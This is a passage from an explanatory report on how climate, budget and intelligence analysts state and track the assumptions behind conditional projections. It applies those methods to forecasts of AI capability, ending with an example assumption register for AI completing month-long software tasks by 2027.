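This version is more than twice as long, but someone who expects investment to collapse can accept all of it. It gives the starting year, so readers can check the multiplication, and it includes spending as a condition. If the box had room for only two sentences, the third could move to the main text, because readers would still see from the "if" in the second what the projection depends on.

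## What climate and budget projections show

Climate scientists and government budget analysts have published conditional projections for decades. Their record shows how readers can lose track of the conditions, even when researchers state them clearly, and how analysts can trace an error to the assumption that caused it.

### How climate scientists separate emissions from warming

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2022), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a possible future path of a quantity, often computed with a model. Unlike predictions, projections depend on assumptions, for example about the economy and technology, "that may or may not be realised". A climate prediction, or forecast, starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen over the following seasons or decades.

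Warming by 2100 depends heavily on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which a model of the atmosphere and oceans can't calculate. Researchers therefore use models of the economy, energy and land use to produce emissions scenarios, and climate models to calculate how the climate would respond to each one.

For its 2013–14 assessment, the IPCC used four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. Each is named after its radiative forcing in 2100, the change in the balance between energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, in watts per square metre. Researchers kept the pathways separate from any one account of how society develops so that others could combine them with different accounts.

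The highest pathway, RCP8.5, assumed high population growth and low income growth. A later version, SSP5-8.5, reached the same forcing with low population growth and high income growth. Someone who finds both combinations of growth unlikely can still accept the estimate of how much the planet would warm at that level of forcing.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, give preliminary warming estimates for two of them:

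| Scenario | Assumption | Central estimate for 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Governments keep the policies they had in 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.1–3.7°C |
| High | Governments roll back climate policies, and clean energy spreads more slowly | 3.3°C | 2.5–4.4°C |

The half-degree difference between the rows comes from emissions. The range within each row, which is more than three times as wide, comes from uncertainty about how the climate responds. A single range covering both would hide which uncertainty mattered more.

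Dividing the work also has drawbacks. In the previous round, about five years passed between the first scenario data and the final climate model runs, so the years 2015 to 2020 were already over when the results came out. The new scenarios also assume that climate change does not damage the economies producing the emissions, because other researchers estimate that damage later. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge the scenarios plausible only on this assumption, which matters most when warming is high.

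### The dispute over probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios from six modelling teams. It called them equally valid and gave none of them a probability.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that responding to global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted research on all the potential outcomes instead of guesses about the most likely ones.

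The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Schneider's side argued that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. The other side argued that the uncertainty is "deep", meaning that researchers don't know or don't agree on the right models, the values to put in them or how the parts interact. An expert's probability could then misrepresent how little anyone knows.

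Users soon did what Schneider had predicted. Two weeks after Grubler and Nakicenovic's article, Wigley and Raper (2001) published a probability range for warming. The IPCC had not assigned probabilities to its scenarios, so Wigley and Raper treated 35 of them as equally likely. They found a 90% chance that the world would warm by 1.7 to 4.9°C between 1990 and 2100.

Equal weighting makes probabilities depend on which scenarios researchers happened to write, even though it can look neutral. Suppose one of four scenarios involves a coal boom. Equal weighting gives the boom a 25% chance. If two more teams each add their own version of it, the chance rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about coal.

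This supports Schneider's claim about readers, but it doesn't show that experts could have supplied better numbers. Twenty-five years later, Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because the available methods rely on judgements that researchers don't widely share. They require every scenario to have a non-negligible chance, and they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. That gives readers a rough ranking without false precision, which the OECD doesn't offer for its four AI scenarios.

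### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was one of many "baseline" scenarios, which assume no additional efforts to limit climate change. Researchers chose it to represent the high end of that group, at around the 90th percentile. Under RCP8.5, global emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Other baselines had much lower emissions, some as low as those of RCP4.5, a pathway with about half the forcing of RCP8.5.

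The figure therefore rested on two assumptions: that governments would do nothing more about the climate, and that fossil fuel use would grow unusually fast even for a world without climate policy. The phrase "business as usual" conveys only the first. Hausfather and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Even Schneider, who had asked for probabilities, called an earlier fossil-intensive scenario "business as usual" in *The worst-case scenario* (2009).

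The 90th percentile describes RCP8.5's position among published scenarios. It is easy to misread as a 10% chance of something worse, but *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, a 2024 study, explains that the scenarios' writers never meant them to be equally likely.

*Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Hausfather and Peters, January 2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They considered it less plausible each year because clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

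The replies were mixed, but they disputed the importance and effects of the argument more than the label itself:

- Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, was willing to drop the term "business as usual", which the IPCC had already suggested doing, but did not consider the change very substantive. Schmidt's reply was *BAU wow wow* (2020).
- Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument.
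- Phil Duffy, another climate scientist, defended RCP8.5 for planning up to about 2050. Inside Climate News' *The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions* quotes Duffy saying that it had matched cumulative emissions over the previous 15 years almost exactly.

Duffy's evidence is compatible with Hausfather and Peters' argument, because a pathway can closely match the first 15 years and still be wrong about later decades. RCP8.5's most doubtful assumptions about coal apply to those later decades.

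Van Vuuren and colleagues have now dropped emissions as high as RCP8.5's from their scenarios, calling them implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. President Trump responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 described what would happen if emissions rose very fast, and slower growth in emissions doesn't refute that. Some critics make the stronger objection that its assumptions were never plausible, partly because the world may not have enough recoverable coal.

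Treating RCP8.5 as the path the world was on can also exaggerate progress. The new medium scenario is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5, so a reader who makes this mistake would credit policy and technology with lowering expected warming by that much. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new scenario with the average of the older baselines, which gives about 3.5°C of warming, and estimate a reduction of about 0.7°C, less than half as much.

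### The Congressional Budget Office's baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress nonpartisan estimates of federal spending, revenue and debt, usually for the next ten years. Its baseline generally assumes that current laws will stay in place. If a tax cut is due to expire, the baseline assumes it will, even if most members of Congress expect to renew it.

"Current law" still needs some interpretation. For example, a 1985 law requires the CBO to assume that large benefit programmes continue after their legal authority runs out, and that the spending Congress approves each year keeps pace with inflation.

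The CBO's baseline projection assumes that current law stays in place. The CBO forecasts everything else, including economic growth, interest rates and the number of people who will claim benefits, and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under that assumption. This suits its readers, who control legislation and need to know what would happen if they left it unchanged.

When the CBO expects the condition to matter, it also publishes alternatives. In January 2012, large tax cuts were about to expire and automatic spending cuts were about to begin. The baseline showed federal debt falling to 62% of the economy's annual output by 2022. An alternative scenario, in which Congress extended most of the tax cuts and cancelled the automatic spending cuts, showed debt rising to 94%. Both projections assumed the same economy and population, so the 32-percentage-point gap measured the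 effect of the legal assumptions.

Debt reached about 97% in 2022, close to the alternative scenario's projection, but the match was largely luck. Debt was only about 79% in 2019, before the pandemic brought a recession and trillions of dollars in emergency spending, and neither scenario included a pandemic.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a bill appears to increase or reduce deficits. In 2025, the Senate considered a bill to make permanent many tax cuts that were due to expire. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law. The same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion compared with a baseline that assumed most of the tax cuts would continue. Both figures were correct for their baselines, but readers need to know which baseline each one used to interpret it.

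### How the CBO explains its errors

When the CBO revises its projections, it sorts the changes into three categories:

- **Legislative:** Congress passed a law that the baseline did not include.
- **Economic:** Growth, inflation, interest rates or other economic conditions differed from the forecast.
- **Technical:** Anything else changed, such as how many people used a programme or how much tax people paid on a given income.

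The most famous case is the CBO's January 2001 projection of surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits totalling $6.1 trillion. In 2012, the CBO attributed about $8.5 trillion of the $11.7 trillion difference to legislation, including tax cuts, wars and the response to the financial crisis. It attributed the other $3.2 trillion to economic and technical changes.

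The total error was enormous, but nearly three quarters of it came from a condition the CBO had never claimed would hold. The remaining $3.2 trillion is a better measure of its forecasting, which is why the CBO adjusts for later legislation when it evaluates its past projections.

The categories aren't perfectly separate. A tax cut can change economic growth, and a recession can lead Congress to pass a spending bill. The CBO also records a law's effect using its estimate from when the law passed. If the law turns out to cost more, the extra usually counts as a technical or economic change, which can make legislation look less important than it was.

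### What carries over to AI

A projection's condition is least likely to be lost when it is in the same sentence as the number, because people will quote the number without the rest of the page. RCP8.5's assumptions were public from the beginning, but readers still treated it as a forecast. The International AI Safety Report puts its warning that investment might not last in a technical supplement, where it is even easier to miss.

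The CBO's alternatives are also more informative than scenarios that change many things at once. Whitfill and colleagues did something similar for AI when they changed only the growth of compute, which delayed the projected date for month-long tasks by four years. Readers can see how much that one assumption changes the projection without deciding whether the assumption is correct.

Sorting errors by cause would work for parts of an AI projection too, such as the spending and price-performance behind growth in compute. Suppose a projection assumes that spending grows 70% a year and price-performance 30%, but they actually grow 40% and 49%:

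| | Assumed | Actual | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.70× | 1.40× | 0.82 |
| Price-performance | 1.30× | 1.49× | 1.15 |
| Compute bought | 2.21× | 2.09× | 0.94 |

Both assumptions were well off, but the errors happened to mostly cancel out, so the total is only 6% too high. If chips then stopped improving so quickly, the next projection would be much further off.

### Where the comparison fails

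AI projections have a much shorter record. The CBO has made budget projections since the 1970s, and the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. METR's measurements of time horizons start with a model from 2019, so nobody can yet test a ten-year projection based on them.

Climate scientists also have well-tested physics to connect emissions with warming. They disagree about how strongly the climate responds, but they can estimate a range. AI researchers have no accepted model of how money, chips and research produce capability. They disagree about which inputs matter most, so two people could agree on every future input and still expect very different AI systems.

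Feedback makes it harder to separate a projection's inputs from its results. Climate researchers can leave out the effect of warming on emissions and add the damage from warming later. AI progress can affect its own inputs by increasing revenue and helping with research, and these effects are central to the dispute. A scenario with fixed inputs would leave out much of what could make progress accelerate.

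The CBO's condition is also easier to check, because anyone can read the law. AI companies can change their spending plans at any time, and they rarely disclose how much compute they use for research.

For now, an error analysis of AI projections would therefore leave a large share unexplained. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, steady fourfold growth in compute would explain about two-thirds of the growth rate of time horizons since 2023, and the rest would go into the "technical" category.

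## Key assumptions checks and assumption registers

The Congressional Budget Office can trace its errors because it states its assumptions before it knows the outcome. Intelligence analysts, military planners and civil servants have developed more general methods for listing assumptions, which work even without a formal model. These methods would suit AI projections, although there is little evidence that they make forecasts more accurate.

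### The key assumptions check

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) teaches "structured analytic techniques", which require analysts to write out their reasoning so that others can examine it. In the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 handbook, the agency presents them as a way to cope with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. One of them, the key assumptions check, has four steps:

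1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and note what information would undermine them.

The CIA's example is the hunt for a sniper who shot people around Washington, DC, in October 2002. The prevailing theory was that a white man with military training was acting alone and driving a white van. The table adds what police eventually found:

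| Assumption | The CIA's assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely | True |
| The sniper is acting alone | Highly likely, but not certain | False: there were two |
| The sniper is white | Likely, but ruling out other suspects carries some risk | False |
| The sniper has military training | Possible, but no reason to exclude people without it | True of one of the two |
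| The sniper is driving a white van | Possible, but in need of constant scrutiny | False: they used a blue car |

The check would have helped most with the van, because officers looking only for white vans would have let the snipers drive past. It would have helped less with the number of snipers, since the CIA rated "acting alone" as highly likely even though it wrote the example after the arrests. Listing a belief as an assumption reminds people that it could be wrong, but somebody still has to judge how likely that is.

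*Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide, recommends doing the check at the start of a project, and again when a group has worked on a problem for so long that its views may have hardened. Another guide with the same title, which follows a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, has the group invite outsiders and sort the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

The International AI Safety Report projects in its main text that the largest models of 2030 could use 3,000 times today's compute if recent growth continues. For this projection, the second step would produce at least three premises: investors will keep paying, power and chips will be available, and developers will want to put that much compute into a single training run. The Report discusses the first two, but the third is easy to overlook.

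### The US intelligence standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires this kind of separation in all analysis. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, distinguishes three kinds of statement. *Underlying information* is what analysts have collected. *Assumptions* are suppositions they use to frame or support an argument. *Judgements* are conclusions they draw from the information, their analysis and the assumptions.

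Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills a major gap in the information. They should explain what would follow if the assumption proved wrong, and name indicators that would change their judgement.

ODNI also gives probability words fixed meanings, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely." It bars analysts from stating a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the likelihood of an event with the strength of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report's key information box gives a lower figure than its main text, stating that training compute "could" grow 125-fold by 2030. That statement is incomplete by ODNI's standard because "could" fits any probability above zero.

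Another rule requires analysts to say whether a major judgement differs from their earlier ones and to explain what new information or reasoning changed it. Annual AI assessments would benefit from this rule. If a new edition gives a shorter doubling time, readers need to know whether AI progress sped up, the researchers changed their test tasks, or they measured the trend from a later year.

ODNI can review its agencies' work against these standards, but nobody has similar authority over AI assessments. The standards also don't specify how analysts should find their assumptions or how precisely they should work out the effects.

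### Assumption-based planning

The research organisation RAND developed a method for the US Army whose main purpose is to find hidden assumptions. The Army had been extending trends to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, but after the Cold War ended, no single future looked very likely. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from an existing plan and ask which assumptions it depends on.

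They call an assumption important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were it false. The Army's assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces was not important in this sense, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept would suffer if they weren't. Dewar (2002) renamed these important assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*.

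An assumption is *vulnerable* if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. In Dewar's example of a restaurant dinner for two, the other person's availability is always a load-bearing assumption, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. Every assumption becomes vulnerable over a long enough planning period. For example, continued growth in AI spending is a fairly safe assumption for 2027 but not for 2032.

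For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners prepare three things:

- **Signposts** are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. For dinner on a patio, a forecast of rain is one.
- **Shaping actions** make the assumption more likely to hold, such as booking a table.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case yours breaks down.

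Suppose a government department expects AI to maintain its software from 2028. As a signpost, it could track how well the newest models perform on a sample of its own code. As a shaping action, it could document its older systems so that AI can work on them more easily. As a hedge, it could keep enough programmers to maintain the software without AI.

To find unwritten assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for choices, such as the Army's decision to stress offensive operations, and asking what must be true for each one to make sense. A goal such as training excellent soldiers reveals little, since no army would plan for the opposite. They also look for what a plan leaves out. If an organisation relies on something and never discusses what to do without it, the organisation is probably assuming it will be available.

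This approach revealed 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine that Dewar and colleagues published as examples, they judged only the implicit ones arguably important. If AI projections are similar, their unstated assumptions may matter more than their stated ones.

### The UK government's assumptions log

UK civil servants keep similar lists for forecasts and economic models. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the current edition of the government's guidance on analytical quality, describes an assumptions log that a suitable person or group approves. The log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off.

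The guidance has separate logs for data and for decisions, such as which method to use. AI projections often blur this distinction. METR's success rates are data, starting a trend in 2023 is a decision, and expecting the trend to continue is an assumption.

Analysts can also give data a "sunset date", after which they should refresh or review it. For AI measurements, a level of capability may work better than a date. METR already applies such a limit when it warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its older task suite.

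A draft government template, *Assumptions and decision log guide*, adds a range, a sensitivity score, a date for the next review and a field for other assumptions each entry depends on. The Government Analysis Function wants the checking to be proportionate to the risk and complexity of the analysis, so a blog post about AI trends needs less paperwork than a forecast that a government uses to plan power stations.

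### Whether the techniques improve judgement

Intelligence agencies widely adopted structured techniques before anyone had shown that they worked. RAND's 2016 review found that US agencies did not systematically evaluate them. Its small pilot study found that intelligence reports using the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports. That helps readers who want to know what might happen, but it doesn't show that the reports were right more often. Analysts who chose to use the techniques may also have already been more thorough.

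*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested one of these techniques, analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. On a probability problem, analysts trained in the technique were slightly less accurate than untrained analysts. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. A key assumptions check works differently, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

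*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Chang et al., 2018) gives two reasons why such techniques might fail, one of which is that people can err in either direction. Questioning assumptions tends to make analysts less confident, which helps those who were overconfident and harms those who were underconfident. Cotra's January 2026 forecast illustrates the risk for AI. Its median of 24 hours for the end of the year was already too low, and listing reasons to doubt the recent acceleration could easily have lowered it further.

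Their other reason is that the techniques split one judgement into many small ones. Each is another chance for two analysts, or the same analyst on different days, to give different answers, and a tidy table can hide this inconsistency.

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard textbook on these techniques, defend them largely as a way to make an analyst's thinking visible so that colleagues can challenge it. Dewar and colleagues argue that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and that the better test is whether planners find it useful.

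In the later book, Dewar reports that a typical exercise uncovers at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not noticed. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturing company's plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully considered one.

Satisfied users and a developer's own success stories are weak evidence of better forecasts. But a register can help people find the source of a disagreement even if it doesn't make anyone's forecast more accurate. That benefit is also easier to test, because researchers could ask people on both sides of a dispute to fill in the same blank register and see whether they agree on which entries are data and which are assumptions.

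### A register for month-long software tasks

Nobody appears to have published a full assumption register for an AI projection. The closest example concerns a model's existing capabilities. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

The example below is original, and no forecaster has endorsed it. It examines the claim that AI will complete month-long software tasks at 50% success by the end of 2027, counting a month as 167 hours of human work. The time needed is:

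months = d × log₂(167 ÷ h) ÷ g

Here h is the current 50% horizon in hours, d is its doubling time in months, and g is the horizon's future growth rate relative to the rate given by d. If growth continues at the same rate, g is 1, and if the rate halves, g is 0.5.

In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By November, as Faisal reports, the best models could complete tasks of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The table compares the two starting points:

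| | From 12 hours, February 2026 | From 40 hours, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 16 months (June 2027) | 9 months (August 2027) |
| Doubling every 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 14 months (February 2028) |
| 4.3 months, but growth halves | 33 months (November 2028) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| 7 months, but growth halves | 53 months (July 2030) | 29 months (April 2029) |

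The two doubling times give dates more than ten months apart with the older starting point, but less than six months apart with the newer one, because fewer doublings remain.

At 4.3 months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 50 hours by November, so the new figure makes the date slightly later. That difference means little, because the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain and the new figure comes from different tasks.

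The register starts from 40 hours and a doubling time of 4.3 months, which puts the milestone in mid-August 2027, with about four and a half months to spare before the end of the year. The entries run from the largest possible effect to the smallest, and each effect is calculated with everything else unchanged.

One entry concerns the gap between test tasks and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The register uses Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work, on the assumption that the factor applies at 50% success as well as at 80% and that it stays constant.

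| Statement | Kind | Basis | Range | Who disputes it | Effect on the date | Indicator | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays exponential | Assumption | Good fit since 2019 | From a ceiling below 167 hours to doublings that each take 10% less time | *METR Time Horizons* (slower); AI Futures Project (faster) | Never, or half a month earlier | Two METR updates without a new record, on tasks hard enough to show one | July 2027 |
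| Self-contained, automatically scored tasks are enough | Measurement choice | METR's task suite | Horizons for real work equal, or 33 times shorter | Naam | None, or 22 months later | New internal figures from OpenAI or Google | January 2027 |
| Success in half of attempts is enough | Measurement choice | METR's main measure | 50% or 80% | International AI Safety Report | None, or about 14 months later | METR's next 80% horizons | March 2027 |
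| Compute keeps growing at its past rate until the milestone | Assumption | Data centres and contracts already under way | Past rate, or half of it from now on | Edelman and Ho | None, or 9 months later | Computing power sold per quarter grows less than twofold a year | May 2027 |
| Nobody deliberately slows development | Assumption | No general pause in force | No pause, or six months | Nobody directly, but Lifland and colleagues state it as a condition | None, or 6 months later | A law or agreement that limits training | January 2027 |
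| The trend since 2023 gives the right growth rate | Measurement choice | METR's 131-day doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months per doubling | People who prefer the trend since 2019 | 1 month earlier to 6 months later | Growth between models tested on the same tasks | July 2027 |
| The human task times are accurate | Measurement choice | Successful attempts by paid professionals | Horizons up to 2.3 times too high or too low | ErnestScribbler | 5 months either way | METR releases data on who attempted which tasks | March 2027 |
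| AI speeds up research no more than it does now | Assumption | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Present pace, or twice as fast | Lifland and colleagues | Up to 4 months earlier | A repeat assessment finds further acceleration | February 2027 |
| The best 50% horizon is about 40 hours | Datum | METR's update, as Faisal reports it | 20 to 80 hours | METR considers long horizons uncertain | 4 months either way | METR's next measurement | March 2027 |

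Only one of the nine entries is observed data. Any one of seven entries could by itself push the date past the end of 2027. If the claim were about the end of 2029, only a ceiling on growth could alone push the date past that deadline.

Two of the three largest effects come from what the claim means, not from what will happen. Two people with identical expectations about AI would give dates almost two years apart if one counted success on tidy tasks and the other counted success at OpenAI's internal work. They could settle that dispute by stating two separate claims.

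The compute entry would matter much more for a later milestone. In Whitfill and colleagues' scenario, compute growth slows from 2028. On the register's central path, AI reaches month-long tasks before then, so people who disagree about the slowdown can accept the same date for that milestone.

The indicators are less reliable than they look. Dewar and colleagues say the main difficulty with signposts is making them unambiguous. By the end of June 2027, the horizon would reach about 130 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months and about 80 hours if it doubled every seven. The larger figure is only 1.6 times the smaller, which is within the factor-of-two uncertainty, in either direction, of a single horizon estimate. Comparing several models on the same tasks is more informative, because an error that affects all the human times equally doesn't change the growth rate.

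### Objections to registers

A register can grow so long that nobody reads it. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit on the number of assumptions but say that "2,000 is clearly too many". They advise planners to shorten the list by setting a higher threshold for importance, and to involve the organisation's leaders in deciding what to drop. They also warn against cutting too early, since an assumption that everyone treats as a fact can be the most disruptive if it fails.

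When a claim predicts a date, the threshold for listing an assumption can be set in months. The register above leaves out assumptions that would move the date by less than three months. For example, counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would bring the milestone forward by only about two months. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

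Another complaint is that a list makes every assumption look equally important. Sorting by effect helps, and giving the effect in months is more informative than the low, medium and high ratings in the UK template. But an assumption whose failure would have a large effect may be very unlikely to fail. A ceiling below 167 hours would make the claim permanently false, yet few people who have seen the November results would expect growth to stop so soon. Each side could add its own probability that each assumption fails, which would show whether they disagree about the effect of a failure or its likelihood.

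Listing assumptions in separate rows can also hide how they interact. With a seven-month doubling time, the milestone is about six months later than in the central case. If growth halves, it is nine months later. If both happen, the delay is about 20 months, not the 15 you would get by adding the rows, because the two effects multiply.

Other entries share causes. A fall in investment would slow the growth of compute and leave fewer chips for the AI systems that help with research. If a projection depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 59%, but it rises to 90% if they all hold or all fail together. Entries can also overlap. AI's contribution to research may already explain part of the faster growth since 2023, so someone who uses the faster rate and then adds a further boost from AI could count the same acceleration twice.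 An analyst could record these links in the UK template's field for dependencies, but would still have to calculate their combined effect.

The hardest problem is finding assumptions that nobody has noticed. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, which invites the outsiders to add an obvious one that was missed. AI forecasters have an advantage because their critics are already looking for mistakes. Forecasters could ask a prominent critic to add to the list before they publish.

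Even so, the register above has an omission of this kind. It assumes that somebody could tell when AI reaches the milestone. METR counts only tasks that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task. Researchers would have to find or build month-long tasks that meet this definition, then time people doing them. With METR's usual four attempts, at 167 hours each, one task would take 668 hours of skilled work, and a set of 20 would take more than 13,000. If nobody pays for that, the end of 2027 could pass without anyone knowing whether the claim was true.
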